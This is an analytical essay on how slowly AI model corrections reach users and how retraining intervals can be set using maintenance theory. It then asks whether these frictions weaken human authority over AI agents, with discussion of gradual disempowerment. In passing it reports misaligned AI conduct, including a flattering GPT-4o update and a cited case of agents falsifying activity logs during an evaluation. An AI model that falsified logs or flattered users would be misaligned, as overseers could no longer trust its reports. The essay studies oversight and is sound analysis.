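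Organisations take much longer to fix flaws that seem less urgent. The Record reports that the security company Bitsight scanned more than a million companies, schools and other bodies and found a median fix time of 174 days for flaws in CISA's catalogue and 621 days for the rest. Deadlines may help. CISA required federal agencies to fix catalogued flaws within 15 days on internet-facing systems and 25 days elsewhere. In 2023 it reported that fixes for catalogued flaws came an average of nine days sooner than fixes for others, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems. A purchasing agent that occasionally follows a paid endorsement would alarm few customers, so most might treat its correction more like a less urgent patch.

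### Adoption as a survival curve

A survival curve gives the share of installations that still have the fault at each time after a correction comes out. In the simplest case, the same fraction of the remaining installations switches every day. If h is the half-life, the time in which half of them switch, the share still faulty after t days is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If the half-life h is 30 days, half of the installations are still faulty after 30 days, a quarter after 60 and an eighth after 90. The average wait for the corrected version is h/ln 2, or about 43 days, which matches Verizon's median only by coincidence. The average is longer than the half-life because a few installations wait a very long time.

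Suppose 100 firms like the distributor use the same faulty model, and each places ten forbidden orders a day. During the 30 days that the developer needs to produce a correction, each firm places 300. If half of the firms still using the faulty model then switch to the corrected one every 30 days, each firm places another 430 on average, so more of the damage would come after the release than before it.

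A mix of fast and slow adopters makes the delay worse. Suppose the half-life is 10 days for half of the installations and 156 days for the rest. After 30 days, half of all installations are still faulty, as before, but seven in eight of those belong to the slow group.

| Days after release | Still faulty, all with a half-life of 30 days | Still faulty, mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 50% |
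| 90 | 12.5% | 34% |
| 180 | 1.6% | 22% |
| 360 | 0.02% | 10% |

The average wait in the mixed group is about 120 days instead of 43. A developer that looked only at the first month would see no difference between the two cases.

Real patching looks more like the mixed group. In Qualys's 2025 data, the share of open cases roughly halved between day 7 and day 28. On day 91, 20.6% of cases were still open, but under 5% would have been if the share had kept halving every three weeks. The share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364. Qualys attributes the remaining cases to causes such as old systems, unclear ownership and restrictions on when staff may make changes.

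Cyentia Institute's *Patching, Fast and Slow* describes a similar curve from earlier research, with half of flaws closed in the first month and 16% still open after a year. Closing half of the flaws took 36 days on Microsoft systems but 369 days on network devices. Cyentia distinguishes systems that can install patches automatically from those where staff have to test and install them by hand. Some organisations fix half of their flaws within a month and others take nearly a year, according to Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2*.

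The average time to fix a flaw can hide the slow cases, because it usually leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. Cobalt, a company that tests other firms' security, gives an example in which the average was 67 days. The half-life, or the time it takes to fix half of the findings, was 104 days for the most serious findings and 3.2 years for all findings. An AI developer should therefore ask how many customers still use the faulty version, as well as how quickly the others switched.

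### Why firms delay on purpose

Some of this delay is deliberate, because a patch can break a system that works. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, compare the two risks. As time passes without complaints from other users, a patch becomes less likely to be a bad one. Meanwhile, an unpatched system becomes more likely to suffer an attack. They recommend patching as soon as

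chance of a bad patch × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from it.

Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public list of security flaws to estimate the first of these chances. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 (18%) of those patches. Vendors took a median of 17.5 days to announce a problem, and 500 days in one case. Three of the revised patches were also faulty.

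The chance of a break-in varied too much between sites for a general estimate. Beattie and colleagues suggested that administrators who could not estimate it for their own site wait 10 or 30 days before patching, because discoveries of bad patches slowed after those points. These figures come from only 20 bad patches, all more than two decades old, so the exact days deserve little weight, but the reasoning still applies to AI models.

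Suppose the distributor can switch to a corrected model that has an 18% chance of a hidden fault costing 5 million dollars. Switching at once would cost 900,000 dollars on average. If other customers' experience halves the remaining risk every 17.5 days, waiting the first day reduces the expected loss by about 35,000 dollars. Each day of waiting also costs 5,000 dollars in forbidden orders, so the distributor should wait until the daily benefit falls to that amount, after about seven weeks. If the old model's slow drift in judgement were already costing 300,000 dollars a day, the distributor should switch immediately.

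Waiting like this works only if other firms go first, and Beattie and colleagues note that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it. Waiting may also work less well for AI models than for patches, because firms use the same model for very different jobs. For example, if a corrected model orders the wrong refrigeration parts, a hundred law firms could use it for months without discovering the fault.

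Governments now accept some delay as sensible. In June 2026, CISA (2026) directed federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and defer lower-risk ones. CyberScoop reports that when CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of its flaws needed a fix within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. This approach leaves staff more time for urgent cases. An AI developer could help its customers prioritise in this way by explaining which faults a new version corrects and how serious they are.

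### Pinned versions and notice periods

A developer that hosts a model can replace it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users did not have to install anything, so the correction did not depend on how quickly they updated.

Business customers often want the opposite, so they "pin" a version. Their software then keeps requesting the same dated model until they change it. On OpenAI's service, for example, gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 is a dated version, while gpt-5-mini is an alias that can point to different versions over time. In *Clarification needed*, a customer facing the shutdown of the dated version asks which model the alias will point to and whether switching to it is safe. This caution is reasonable, given how much the Gemini 2.5 Flash update changed a shopping agent's purchases.

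Developers also promise to keep old versions available for a while. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. It may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. Microsoft says it keeps generally available models on Azure for at least a year after launch and gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring them. It may close a model to new customers earlier, but existing customers can use it until the retirement date.

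These promises give customers time to test a replacement, but they can also prolong a fault. If the distributor stayed on the faulty model for a six-month notice period, its agents would place about 1,800 more forbidden orders. OpenAI reserves the right to act sooner over safety or compliance concerns. It might do so for a model that helped people make weapons, but probably not for one with a slight bias towards certain suppliers.

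A retirement date at least limits how long customers can stay on the old version. In the mixed group of fast and slow adopters, a deadline after 180 days would force the last 22% to switch and cut the average wait from about 120 days to 69. This assumes that the deadline doesn't lead the others to wait as well. OpenAI told customers on 11 June 2026 that the original version of GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. A customer that had done nothing by then would have to switch to an untested model or go without one.

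### Why each customer has to test again

A software patch usually changes known lines of code. An engineer with access to the code can read them, work out which functions depend on them and concentrate testing there. Retraining may change a model's behaviour anywhere, including in work unrelated to the correction, and the distributor could not find out whether its agents still forecast demand properly by reading the changed weights.

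The developer cannot do all of this testing for its customers, because it doesn't have their prompts, ordering systems or suppliers. The developer might find that a new version is better on average at reading contracts, while the distributor finds that it misreads one supplier's delivery terms. Each of 100 customers may therefore have to test the same correction. If each needs 50 hours of staff time at 60 dollars an hour, together they spend 300,000 dollars, while the compute for a small patch might cost 125 dollars.

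Frequent releases add to this work. If the distributor needs four weeks to test a new version and the developer releases one every two weeks, the distributor has to skip at least every other release. It can still get the skipped corrections from a later version, but that version also contains more changes that could cause trouble. The developer can make adoption easier by offering the correction separately from other improvements. It can also keep the old version running so that the distributor can move a few agents first and move them back if something goes wrong.

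Automated tests would probably do the most to get corrected versions to users faster. A customer with a good set of test orders could run them on every new version overnight, much as organisations install some software patches automatically. The longest delays would then be at firms that had never written down what they expect their agents to do.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users resist a new version because they like the old one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it unexpectedly removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. According to LPCentre, the removal caused confusion and OpenAI restored access. This was separate from the withdrawal of the flattering update in April.

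On 18 November 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, a version of GPT-4o for developers, on 17 February 2026, and recommended a version of GPT-5.1 instead. By the time of the announcement, users had formed a movement to preserve GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat, one critic, Terre, believed that training on human feedback had made the model especially prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions. Terre saw the movement as evidence of the problem, arguing that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement.

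Some loyal users may have preferred GPT-4o for ordinary reasons, such as its writing style or the way it handled a familiar task, so this argument shouldn't treat them all as victims. But a developer can't rely on users to welcome a correction when they enjoy the fault. The distributor's employees might similarly object if the agents stopped ordering their favourite brands.

OpenAI scheduled the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to remain available to developers until 23 October 2026, eight months after the shutdown date for another version, chatgpt-4o-latest. Software that depended on the May 2024 version could therefore keep using it for almost two and a half years after its release. In some cases OpenAI also lets customers keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

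### Weights that nobody can recall

When a model's weights are downloadable, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but it cannot change, delete or shut down the copies they already have. It may not know who has them. Users may also have trained their own versions from the faulty weights, and each of those would need its own correction.

A hosting service can stop offering an open-weight model to its own customers. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* announced that requests for OpenAI's two open-weight models would fail from 1 May. The withdrawal did not affect copies on other machines.

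If a share c of installations never switches, the survival curve becomes

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × 2^(−t/h).

If 10% of installations never switch and the rest switch with a half-life of 30 days, about 21% are still faulty after 90 days and 10% after a year. Better publicity or easier installation could shorten the half-life, but would reduce the remaining 10% only if it persuaded their owners to switch. Some of these owners will not have heard of the correction, and others may want the old behaviour. For example, a developer can stop hosting a model that helps with fraud, but people who downloaded it to commit fraud have no reason to replace it.

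## When retraining is worth its cost

Engineers have long faced a version of the distributor's problem. A machine that is wearing out costs more to run each month, but an overhaul also costs money, so they have to decide how long to wait before doing one. The theory of maintenance and replacement provides fairly simple formulas for this decision, which also apply to AI workers whose judgement slowly drifts.

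### How often to correct a steady drift

Suppose the daily loss from drift grows by a dollars each day, and a correction costs K dollars and returns the loss to zero. K includes data, evaluation and staff as well as compute. If the distributor corrects its agents every T days, the loss climbs from zero to aT between corrections, so it averages aT/2. The average daily cost is

K/T + aT/2.

A longer interval spreads the price of each correction over more days but lets the drift grow. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −K/T² + a/2, is zero, which gives

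T = √(2K/a).

In the purchasing example, K is 2 million dollars and a is 10,000, so the best interval is 20 days.

| Days between corrections | Corrections, per day | Drift, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 40 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| 60 | 33,000 | 300,000 | 333,000 |

The distributor does not need precise estimates, because correcting at half or twice the ideal interval costs only 25% more. It would have to misjudge the speed of the drift by a factor of four to be that far off. At the ideal interval, the losses from drift since the last correction equal K, the price of a correction. A firm facing steady drift can therefore add up its losses and order a correction when they reach K.

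### Why the lag can cost more than the training

So far, each correction has taken effect at once. If it takes 30 days, the corrected model is already 30 days out of date on its first day of work, and the agents are losing 300,000 dollars a day. For a lag of L days, the average cost becomes

K/T + aT/2 + aL.

The last term does not depend on T, so the best interval is still 20 days if the developer can start one correction before finishing another. The total is then $500,000 a day. If corrections cannot overlap, the interval must be at least 30 days and the total rises to about $517,000 a day.

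| Change | Daily cost with overlap | Daily cost without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 517,000 |
| Corrections cost half as much | 441,000 | 483,000 |
| Lag falls to 15 days | 350,000 | 350,000 |

Halving the lag saves much more than halving the price of corrections. Without overlap, the cost would still be 450,000 dollars a day even if corrections were free. Staff could place all 100,000 orders by hand for 500,000 dollars a day, so if the drift did not affect the staff, the distributor would gain nothing from its AI workers until it shortened the lag.

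This conclusion depends on how fast the agents drift. Suppose drift adds a dollars to the daily loss each day, the ideal interval between corrections is T days, and the lag is L days. At that interval, corrections and the drift between them together cost aT dollars a day, while the lag costs aL. The lag therefore matters more than the price when it is longer than the ideal interval. If drift added only 100 dollars to the daily loss each day, the ideal interval would be 200 days. Halving the price would then save about 5,900 dollars a day, while halving the lag would save only 1,500.

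A lag can also disrupt a retraining schedule. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated models that classify a stream of data and can be retrained only a limited number of times, one retraining at a time. When retraining took 520 steps and was scheduled every 500, the system skipped every other retraining and completed only about ten of the 20 it was allowed. Similarly, a distributor that kept to a 20-day schedule despite a 30-day lag would correct its agents only every 40 days, at a cost of 550,000 dollars a day. It would do better to start each correction as soon as the last one finished.

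In Dasari's simulations, a long lag lowered the accuracy of regularly retrained models by less than one percentage point when the data changed once, suddenly or gradually, and by 4.9 points when the data kept switching between two patterns. The distributor's data never stops drifting, so its losses from lag should be larger than those from a single change.

### Sudden failures and planned replacement

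Some faults appear suddenly, for instance when a supplier changes its ordering system and the agents start ordering the wrong quantities. The corresponding policy for machines is age replacement, in which engineers replace a part when it fails or reaches a set age, whichever comes first. In *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, Barlow and Hunter (1960) worked out when to maintain equipment to keep it running for the largest share of the time, and showed that the same solutions can minimise cost.

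Let R(t) be the chance that a part lasts at least t days. A planned replacement costs c_p, and a failure costs c_f, including the replacement that follows. The average daily cost is

[c_p × R(T) + c_f × (1 − R(T))] / ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt.

The top line is the expected cost of one replacement cycle, and the bottom line is its expected length.

If failures strike at a constant rate λ, R(t) is e^(−λt) and the formula simplifies to

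λc_f + λc_p / (e^(λT) − 1).

Without planned replacement, the cost would be only the first term. Planned replacement adds the second term, which is always positive, so it only raises the cost. A new part is as likely to fail tomorrow as an old one, so replacing the old one prevents no failures. ReliaWiki's *Preventive Maintenance* likewise advises planned replacement only for components whose failure rate increases.

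Suppose the agents fail suddenly every 100 days on average. Each failure costs 10 million dollars, including the repair, and a planned retraining costs 2 million. Without planned retraining, failures cost an average of 100,000 dollars a day. If the failure rate is constant, retraining every 58 days raises the average cost to about 125,000 dollars a day. If the rate instead rises in proportion to the time since the last retraining, the same schedule lowers the cost to about 72,000. The distributor should check whether failures become more common as a model gets older before paying for regular retraining.

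The rare fault also has a constant rate. Routine retraining on recent data would not reduce it unless the new data addressed the cause.

### When a correction fails

The formulas above assume that every correction works. *Imperfect repair* (Brown and Proschan, 1983) models a device that each repair makes as good as new with probability p. Otherwise, the device works again but is only as good as it was just before it failed.

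If each correction has a 60% chance of working, the distributor will need an average of 1.67 attempts (1/0.6). This raises the expected cost from $2 million to $3.3 million and the expected time from 30 days to 50. There is a 16% chance that two attempts will not be enough.

Drift makes failed attempts even more expensive, because the losses grow with the square of the waiting time. If the first attempt works, drift costs the distributor 4.5 million dollars. The average loss, allowing for failed attempts, is 17.5 million. The distributor could save money by paying for two different corrections at once. If their chances of success are independent, at least one works 84% of the time. Average spending on corrections rises to about 4.8 million dollars, but the average loss from drift falls to 7.4 million. Two corrections based on the same mistaken diagnosis would probably fail together, so the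 second should test a different explanation of the fault.

Other corrections may work only partly. Bartholomew-Biggs, Zuo and Li model maintenance schedules in which each service makes equipment effectively younger, but not as good as new. If each correction removes 80% of the accumulated drift, and we ignore the lag, the best interval between corrections falls from 20 days to 16 and the cost rises from 200,000 dollars a day to 245,000. Partial corrections are therefore worth making more often than complete ones.

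### Waiting until a threshold is crossed

Retraining at a fixed interval suits steady drift, but drift can speed up or slow down. The alternative is to wait until some measure of wear crosses a threshold. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, the experienced manager in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, made this kind of decision. An engine's running costs and risk of breakdown rose with its mileage, and each month Zurcher could keep it or replace it for about 8,000 dollars.

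In Rust's simplest model, the best policy is to replace the engine as soon as its mileage passes a fixed threshold. The threshold is higher if replacement is expensive and lower if running costs rise quickly. This may explain why Zurcher replaced engines in some newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier than in older ones, even though the newer buses' engines cost about a quarter more to replace. Rust inferred that running costs rose faster in the newer buses.

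But the records did not fit a single threshold. Zurcher replaced some engines after about 82,000 miles and others after 387,000. Rust attributed this to things Zurcher knew about each engine that the mileage records did not show. A fuller model included this information as a random element, so that the chance of replacement rises with mileage instead of jumping from zero to one. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* later found discrepancies in how researchers had processed the data, but correcting them changed the estimates only modestly.

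The time since the last correction is a useful guide to when the distributor should correct its agents again, but audit results, complaints and changes at suppliers may justify acting sooner or later. The distributor can also set its threshold in dollars. With no lag, it should correct the agents when the daily loss reaches 200,000 dollars, because each further day of waiting would cost more than the average day over a whole cycle.

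A lag complicates this rule. If the distributor orders a correction when the loss reaches 200,000 dollars a day, the loss will have grown to 500,000 by the time the corrected model arrives 30 days later. The new model will start with a loss of 300,000, which is above the threshold. The distributor should therefore count only the drift since it collected the data for the latest correction.

### Experiments with retraining schedules

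Researchers have compared these policies on ordinary machine-learning models, such as those that predict electricity prices or flight delays. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) weighed the cost of retraining against the extra errors of an outdated model, counting only errors on the kinds of question users ask. For example, if only the prices of studio apartments change, a firm that estimates the prices of mansions has little reason to retrain its model.

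They developed three policies. One retrains when the current cost of errors passes a threshold, another when the accumulated cost does, and the third at a fixed interval. They tuned the settings on past data and compared the results with the best schedule they could find in hindsight. For electricity price prediction, the table shows averages over a range of retraining costs. ADWIN and DDM are standard detectors that trigger retraining whenever they find a change in the data or in the model's error rate.

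| Policy | Retrainings | Accuracy | Cost above the best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on current cost | 2.4 | 68% | 8% |
| Threshold on accumulated cost | 5.1 | 69% | 40% |
| Fixed interval | 7.8 | 70% | 64% |
| Never retrain | 0 | 64% | 17% |
| ADWIN | 20.0 | 72% | 286% |
| DDM | 11.6 | 73% | 157% |

The detectors produced the most accurate models, but they retrained so often that never retraining would have cost much less. For flight delays, however, never retraining cost 141% more than the best schedule, and all three new policies came within about 6% of that schedule's cost.

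*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses the records of a few earlier models to forecast how well the current model and possible new ones will perform. The method retrains if a cautious estimate of the total future cost is lower with retraining than without. It had the lowest cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets and came a close second on the other. On electricity price data, it retrained 0.1 times on average when the cost of retraining was high and 2.5 times when it was low. The best schedules in hindsight retrained 0 and 5.6 times, so the method retrained too rarely when the cost was low.

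Regol and colleagues also give a quick test of whether to retrain at all. Let α be the price of one retraining divided by what it would cost to get every decision wrong for one period. Let L be the most that one additional period of newer data can change the error rate. Over T periods, the best number of retrainings is at most

T − √(α/L).

Suppose one retraining costs as much as a month of entirely wrong decisions (α = 1), and each month of newer data changes the error rate by at most half a percentage point. Over a year, the limit is 12 − √200, which is below zero, so the firm should not retrain.

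Dasari's simulations favoured a simple retraining schedule. They included 3,933 runs on artificial data and on data about network attacks and loan defaults. The table shows accuracy on the artificial data after the drift began, for models that did not change between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
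| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN detects a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Chance variation often triggered the error threshold, which used up most of its retrainings before the real change. ADWIN missed many gradual changes. After a sudden change, a long lag raised the error threshold's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7% by preventing some of the wasted retrainings. Models that also learned a little from every new example did about equally well under all the policies, including never retraining. That result depended on simple models and on learning the right answer immediately, which a purchasing agent rarely does.

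*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) reports the opposite ranking from a small artificial test, in which retraining triggered by errors beat retraining at regular intervals. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also found that fixed intervals did badly on data without a regular rhythm. The results probably differ because of how reliable the error signal is and whether wasted retrainings use up a fixed budget. The distributor's drift is gradual and hard to measure, which favours retraining on a schedule.

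Operators can also respond to a warning by alerting staff or returning to the previous model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that can take either step or retrain, and that tries out each retrained model on a limited scale first. It did not always match simpler policies, contrary to the researchers' expectations. When the cost of retraining was low, policies that retrained frequently did better. At higher costs, the more careful policy beat three common alternatives at once on four of 13 data streams, and only within certain cost ranges. When a retraining cost no more than a single error, removing the trial stage, and with it the rollbacks, improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams. Careful release procedures are therefore not always worth their cost, though a bad purchasing model could do far more damage than a bad model in these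 tests.

None of these scheduling experiments used language-model agents, whose problems may lie outside the model. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested such agents over 50 to 200 work sessions without changing their weights. Accuracy tended to decline as the agents' stored notes lost details, filled up with similar entries or became outdated. A stronger model helped only with the steps it carried out. For example, many errors remained when it read the notes but a separate search tool selected them. A distributor whose agents are getting worse should therefore check their memory before paying for retraining.

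### Where AI workers differ from machines

Rust assumed that each bus's mileage and engine replacements were independent of those of other buses, but copies of an AI model are not independent. If each of 2,000 independent agents failed on average once every 1,000 days, the distributor would have about two failures a day and could easily work around them. If the copies all fail together, it may have no failures for years and then lose all its purchasing agents at once. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case the distributor needs a reserve, such as staff or a different model, that can take over the whole job.

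Reliability researchers can model some shared causes of failure. Niu (2026), in *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects*, models parts of a product that wear out together because of how it was made and the conditions it works in. But agents that share weights are also all the same age, so the distributor cannot save money by correcting only the oldest. When ages differ, an operator that takes account of each item's age can do up to 50% better than one that replaces everything at the best fixed interval, according to *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026).

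Staff may also miss drift. If they noticed only a quarter of the losses, the square-root rule would give an interval of 40 days, which costs 25% more than the best interval. If they noticed nothing, a threshold would never trigger a correction, and after a year the agents would be losing more than $3.6 million a day. Losses could go unnoticed with language-model agents, since Zhu and colleagues found that fluent, complete answers often hid the loss of information. The distributor should therefore combine a threshold with a maximum interval between thorough checks.

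The formulas also assume that later savings can make up for any loss. That is reasonable for overpriced supplies, but not for a faulty part that kills someone or an order large enough to bankrupt the firm. Choosing the best retraining interval does not adequately address such risks, so the distributor should cap order sizes or require human approval for dangerous goods, and suspend the agents if those limits fail.

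Finally, retraining a model to correct it can damage its other abilities, whereas Zurcher considered rebuilt engines at least as good as new ones. Replacing the model can also disrupt an agent's memory. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model partway through the work, memory systems that searched stored records lost almost nothing. But in one system that repeatedly rewrote its own notes, the agent lost an additional 64 percentage points of its stored facts.

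Suppose each correction adds 10,000 dollars to the distributor's daily costs until a completely new model arrives after a year. Corrections early in the year add this cost for longer than late ones, but the average is half a year, or about 1.8 million dollars per correction. The total cost of a correction is then 3.8 million dollars instead of 2 million, and the best interval between corrections rises from 20 days to 28. The agents should therefore be corrected less often if corrections do lasting damage, but more often if corrections only partly work.

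## How far the frictions weaken a principal's authority

A distributor may have the right to retrain its purchasing agents and still leave them uncorrected for years, because fixing each fault would cost more than tolerating it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company, for example, but top executives may dominate its board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

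### Why an uninformed principal accepts proposals

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent investigates several projects that look alike at first and recommends one. The principal can overrule the agent, but she has to spend time and effort to learn what the projects are worth. If she finds out, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts the recommendation, because a project chosen blindly could be much worse and the agent's favourite usually has some value for her.

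Let B be the value of the principal's best project and α the share of that value she gets, on average, from the agent's favourite. If E and e are the chances that she and the agent learn what the projects are worth, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B,

minus the cost of her effort. Suppose B is 100 dollars, α is 0.95 and the agent is always well informed. The principal gets 95 dollars by accepting blindly and 100 by investigating successfully, so it makes no sense for her to spend more than 5 dollars on investigating. The better the agent's aims match hers, the less she checks and the more real authority the agent has.

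The distributor is in this position with nearly every order. If one order in 10,000 is forbidden and each forbidden order costs 500 dollars, the average loss is five cents per order. A one-minute check by staff paid 60 dollars an hour costs a dollar. Aghion and Tirole show that principals also investigate less when they have too many subordinates or too little time, and agents that place 100,000 orders a day create both problems.

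The power to retrain most resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can intervene afterwards at a cost. She intervenes only when she would lose more by not doing so. If a correction costs 2 million dollars, the agents effectively decide every question on which the distributor stands to lose less than that.

However, retraining changes how an agent makes all its later decisions, while overruling it reverses only one. In the model's terms, retraining raises α. Aghion and Tirole hold α fixed, though they mention that training new employees can raise it. A distributor that chose well-trained agents has therefore already used much of its influence, even if it never retrains them.

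Aghion and Tirole also distinguish a superior who is ignorant of a decision from one who understands it but lets it pass because it matters little to her. The distributor still has real authority over its forbidden orders if it has measured them at 5,000 dollars a day and decided to tolerate them, but it has only formal authority if it has not noticed them.

An AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers sign every decision, according to Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*. Park also calculates how hard it is to change a model's recommendation. If the model favours an option with probability p, then the smallest change that brings it to an even split, measured as a KL divergence, is

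½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))).

This is 0.51 for a model that favours the option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. In tests on business decisions, alignment training made a Llama model much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. If the distributor's agents strongly favour established suppliers, the distributor may be unable to persuade them to try cheaper ones during a price war, and would depend on whoever can retrain them.

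### How control can slip away

Faults can be too small to be worth correcting one at a time but expensive together. Suppose the agents have 50 faults that each cost $1,000 a day. Correcting one for $2 million would take 2,000 days to pay for itself, so the distributor tolerates them all and loses $50,000 a day. If one round of retraining could remove all 50 for the same price, it would pay for itself in 40 days. But if each fault affects a different department, perhaps nobody adds up the losses.

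The distributor may also become unable, in practice, to suspend its agents. If an order takes five minutes by hand, 100,000 orders would keep more than 1,000 people busy for a full working day. If the distributor has kept only 50 buyers, they can place 4,800 in that time. It still has the right to switch the agents off, but its customers would soon run out of goods if it did.

Meanwhile, the people who could diagnose a fault leave. If the distributor had 200 experienced buyers when it introduced the agents, and a fifth of those remaining leave each year without being replaced, 66 will be left after five years and 21 after ten. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms to stop investing in people's skills even earlier, as soon as they think AI will take over the work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026)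 describes a scenario in which, by about 2049, people keep formal authority but lack the expertise to contest any decision, because each decision that bypassed them weakened their ability to judge the next.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on whole societies. People influence economies and governments by spending and voting, but also because these systems need their work. A government needs taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. As AI takes over such work, people could lose both kinds of influence, even if no AI system seeks power. Competition would speed this up, because firms that kept close human oversight would fall behind others.

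Retraining would be a poor remedy for this drift, since Kulveit and colleagues argue that it can occur while every AI system follows the goals it was given. For example, agents that always find the lowest price, as the distributor asked, might together drive small suppliers out of business, leaving the distributor without them when a large supplier failed.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that the people who run states and AI companies would keep their power if AI did what they wanted, because truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. He thinks power is far more likely to end up with a few people than to be lost by everyone. He also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond with AI's help, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control. For the distributor, this reply depends heavily on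 the truthful adviser, because an adviser that relies on paid endorsements as much as the purchasing agents do would give no warning.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and organised opposition. Suppliers who lose orders because of paid endorsements might well sue, and employees might protest. But opposition can also protect a fault, as it did when users campaigned to keep GPT-4o.

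In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. If they are right, the distributor will probably keep many of its buyers for years after AI could replace them, and can use that time to learn which checks it needs. They also see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. An organisation that is slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to set up those checks.

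Other recent writers also expect people to remain involved. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that agents will usually work inside existing organisations, where a lawyer, for example, remains accountable for advice an agent helped prepare. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), reject the idea of a truly post-human bureaucracy. They see language models as a way of reorganising relations among people, like markets and bureaucracies.

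Even serious dependence on AI need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A distributor that waits 30 days for a correction temporarily loses some control. The loss would be much closer to permanent if the distributor could neither find the fault nor work without the agents.

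### The comparison with human employees

Correcting AI workers can look very cheap compared with correcting people. In 2012, Heather Boushey and Sarah Jane Glynn of the Center for American Progress, a research organisation, reviewed case studies and found that replacing an employee typically costs about a fifth of a year's salary, or 12,000 dollars for a buyer who earns 60,000. The distributor's 2,000 AI workers do the work of about 1,000 buyers. Replacing that many buyers would cost 12 million dollars, while correcting the AI workers costs 2 million, or 1,000 dollars each.

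But 1,000 human buyers would rarely all have the same fault. If ten of them took favours from suppliers, the distributor could replace those ten for 120,000 dollars. Retraining the AI workers would be cheaper only if the distributor had to replace at least 167 of the human buyers.

An employer can also try to change people's habits, which costs less than replacing them but can be very slow. In a well-known success that Didier Pittet and colleagues described in 2000, a campaign at a Geneva hospital raised staff compliance with hand-cleaning rules from 48% in 1994 to 66% in 1997. After three years, staff still neglected a simple and important habit about a third of the time. A successful correction to a model, by contrast, changes every copy that the distributor switches over, and any copy it starts later has the correction from the start.

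Developers' ability to modify AI quickly may increase dependence on it. Kulveit and colleagues list this ability among the reasons that firms will prefer AI to human workers.

Employers can threaten staff with dismissal or liability. When a firm dismisses a buyer for taking favours, other buyers may become more careful about all kinds of misconduct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that these threats do not deter an AI agent. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes adjusting a model after an incident as engineering feedback, which does not make the model accountable. The distributor therefore depends more on retraining than an employer does on any single way of influencing staff.

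### Noticing drift and stopping work

How much authority the distributor keeps depends first on whether it notices drift. People quickly notice obvious faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery, but *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) warns that gradual drift can get past compliance checks. It also cites experiments in which firmly telling agents to pursue only their assigned goal reduced drift in every model tested, so a firm may be able to prevent some drift that it would struggle to detect.

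Many firms do not know which agents they have. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents in use, and only a fifth had a procedure for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough. The paper also describes agents that falsified their activity logs during an evaluation in July 2026. The distributor should therefore check deliveries and payments as well as its agents' own records.

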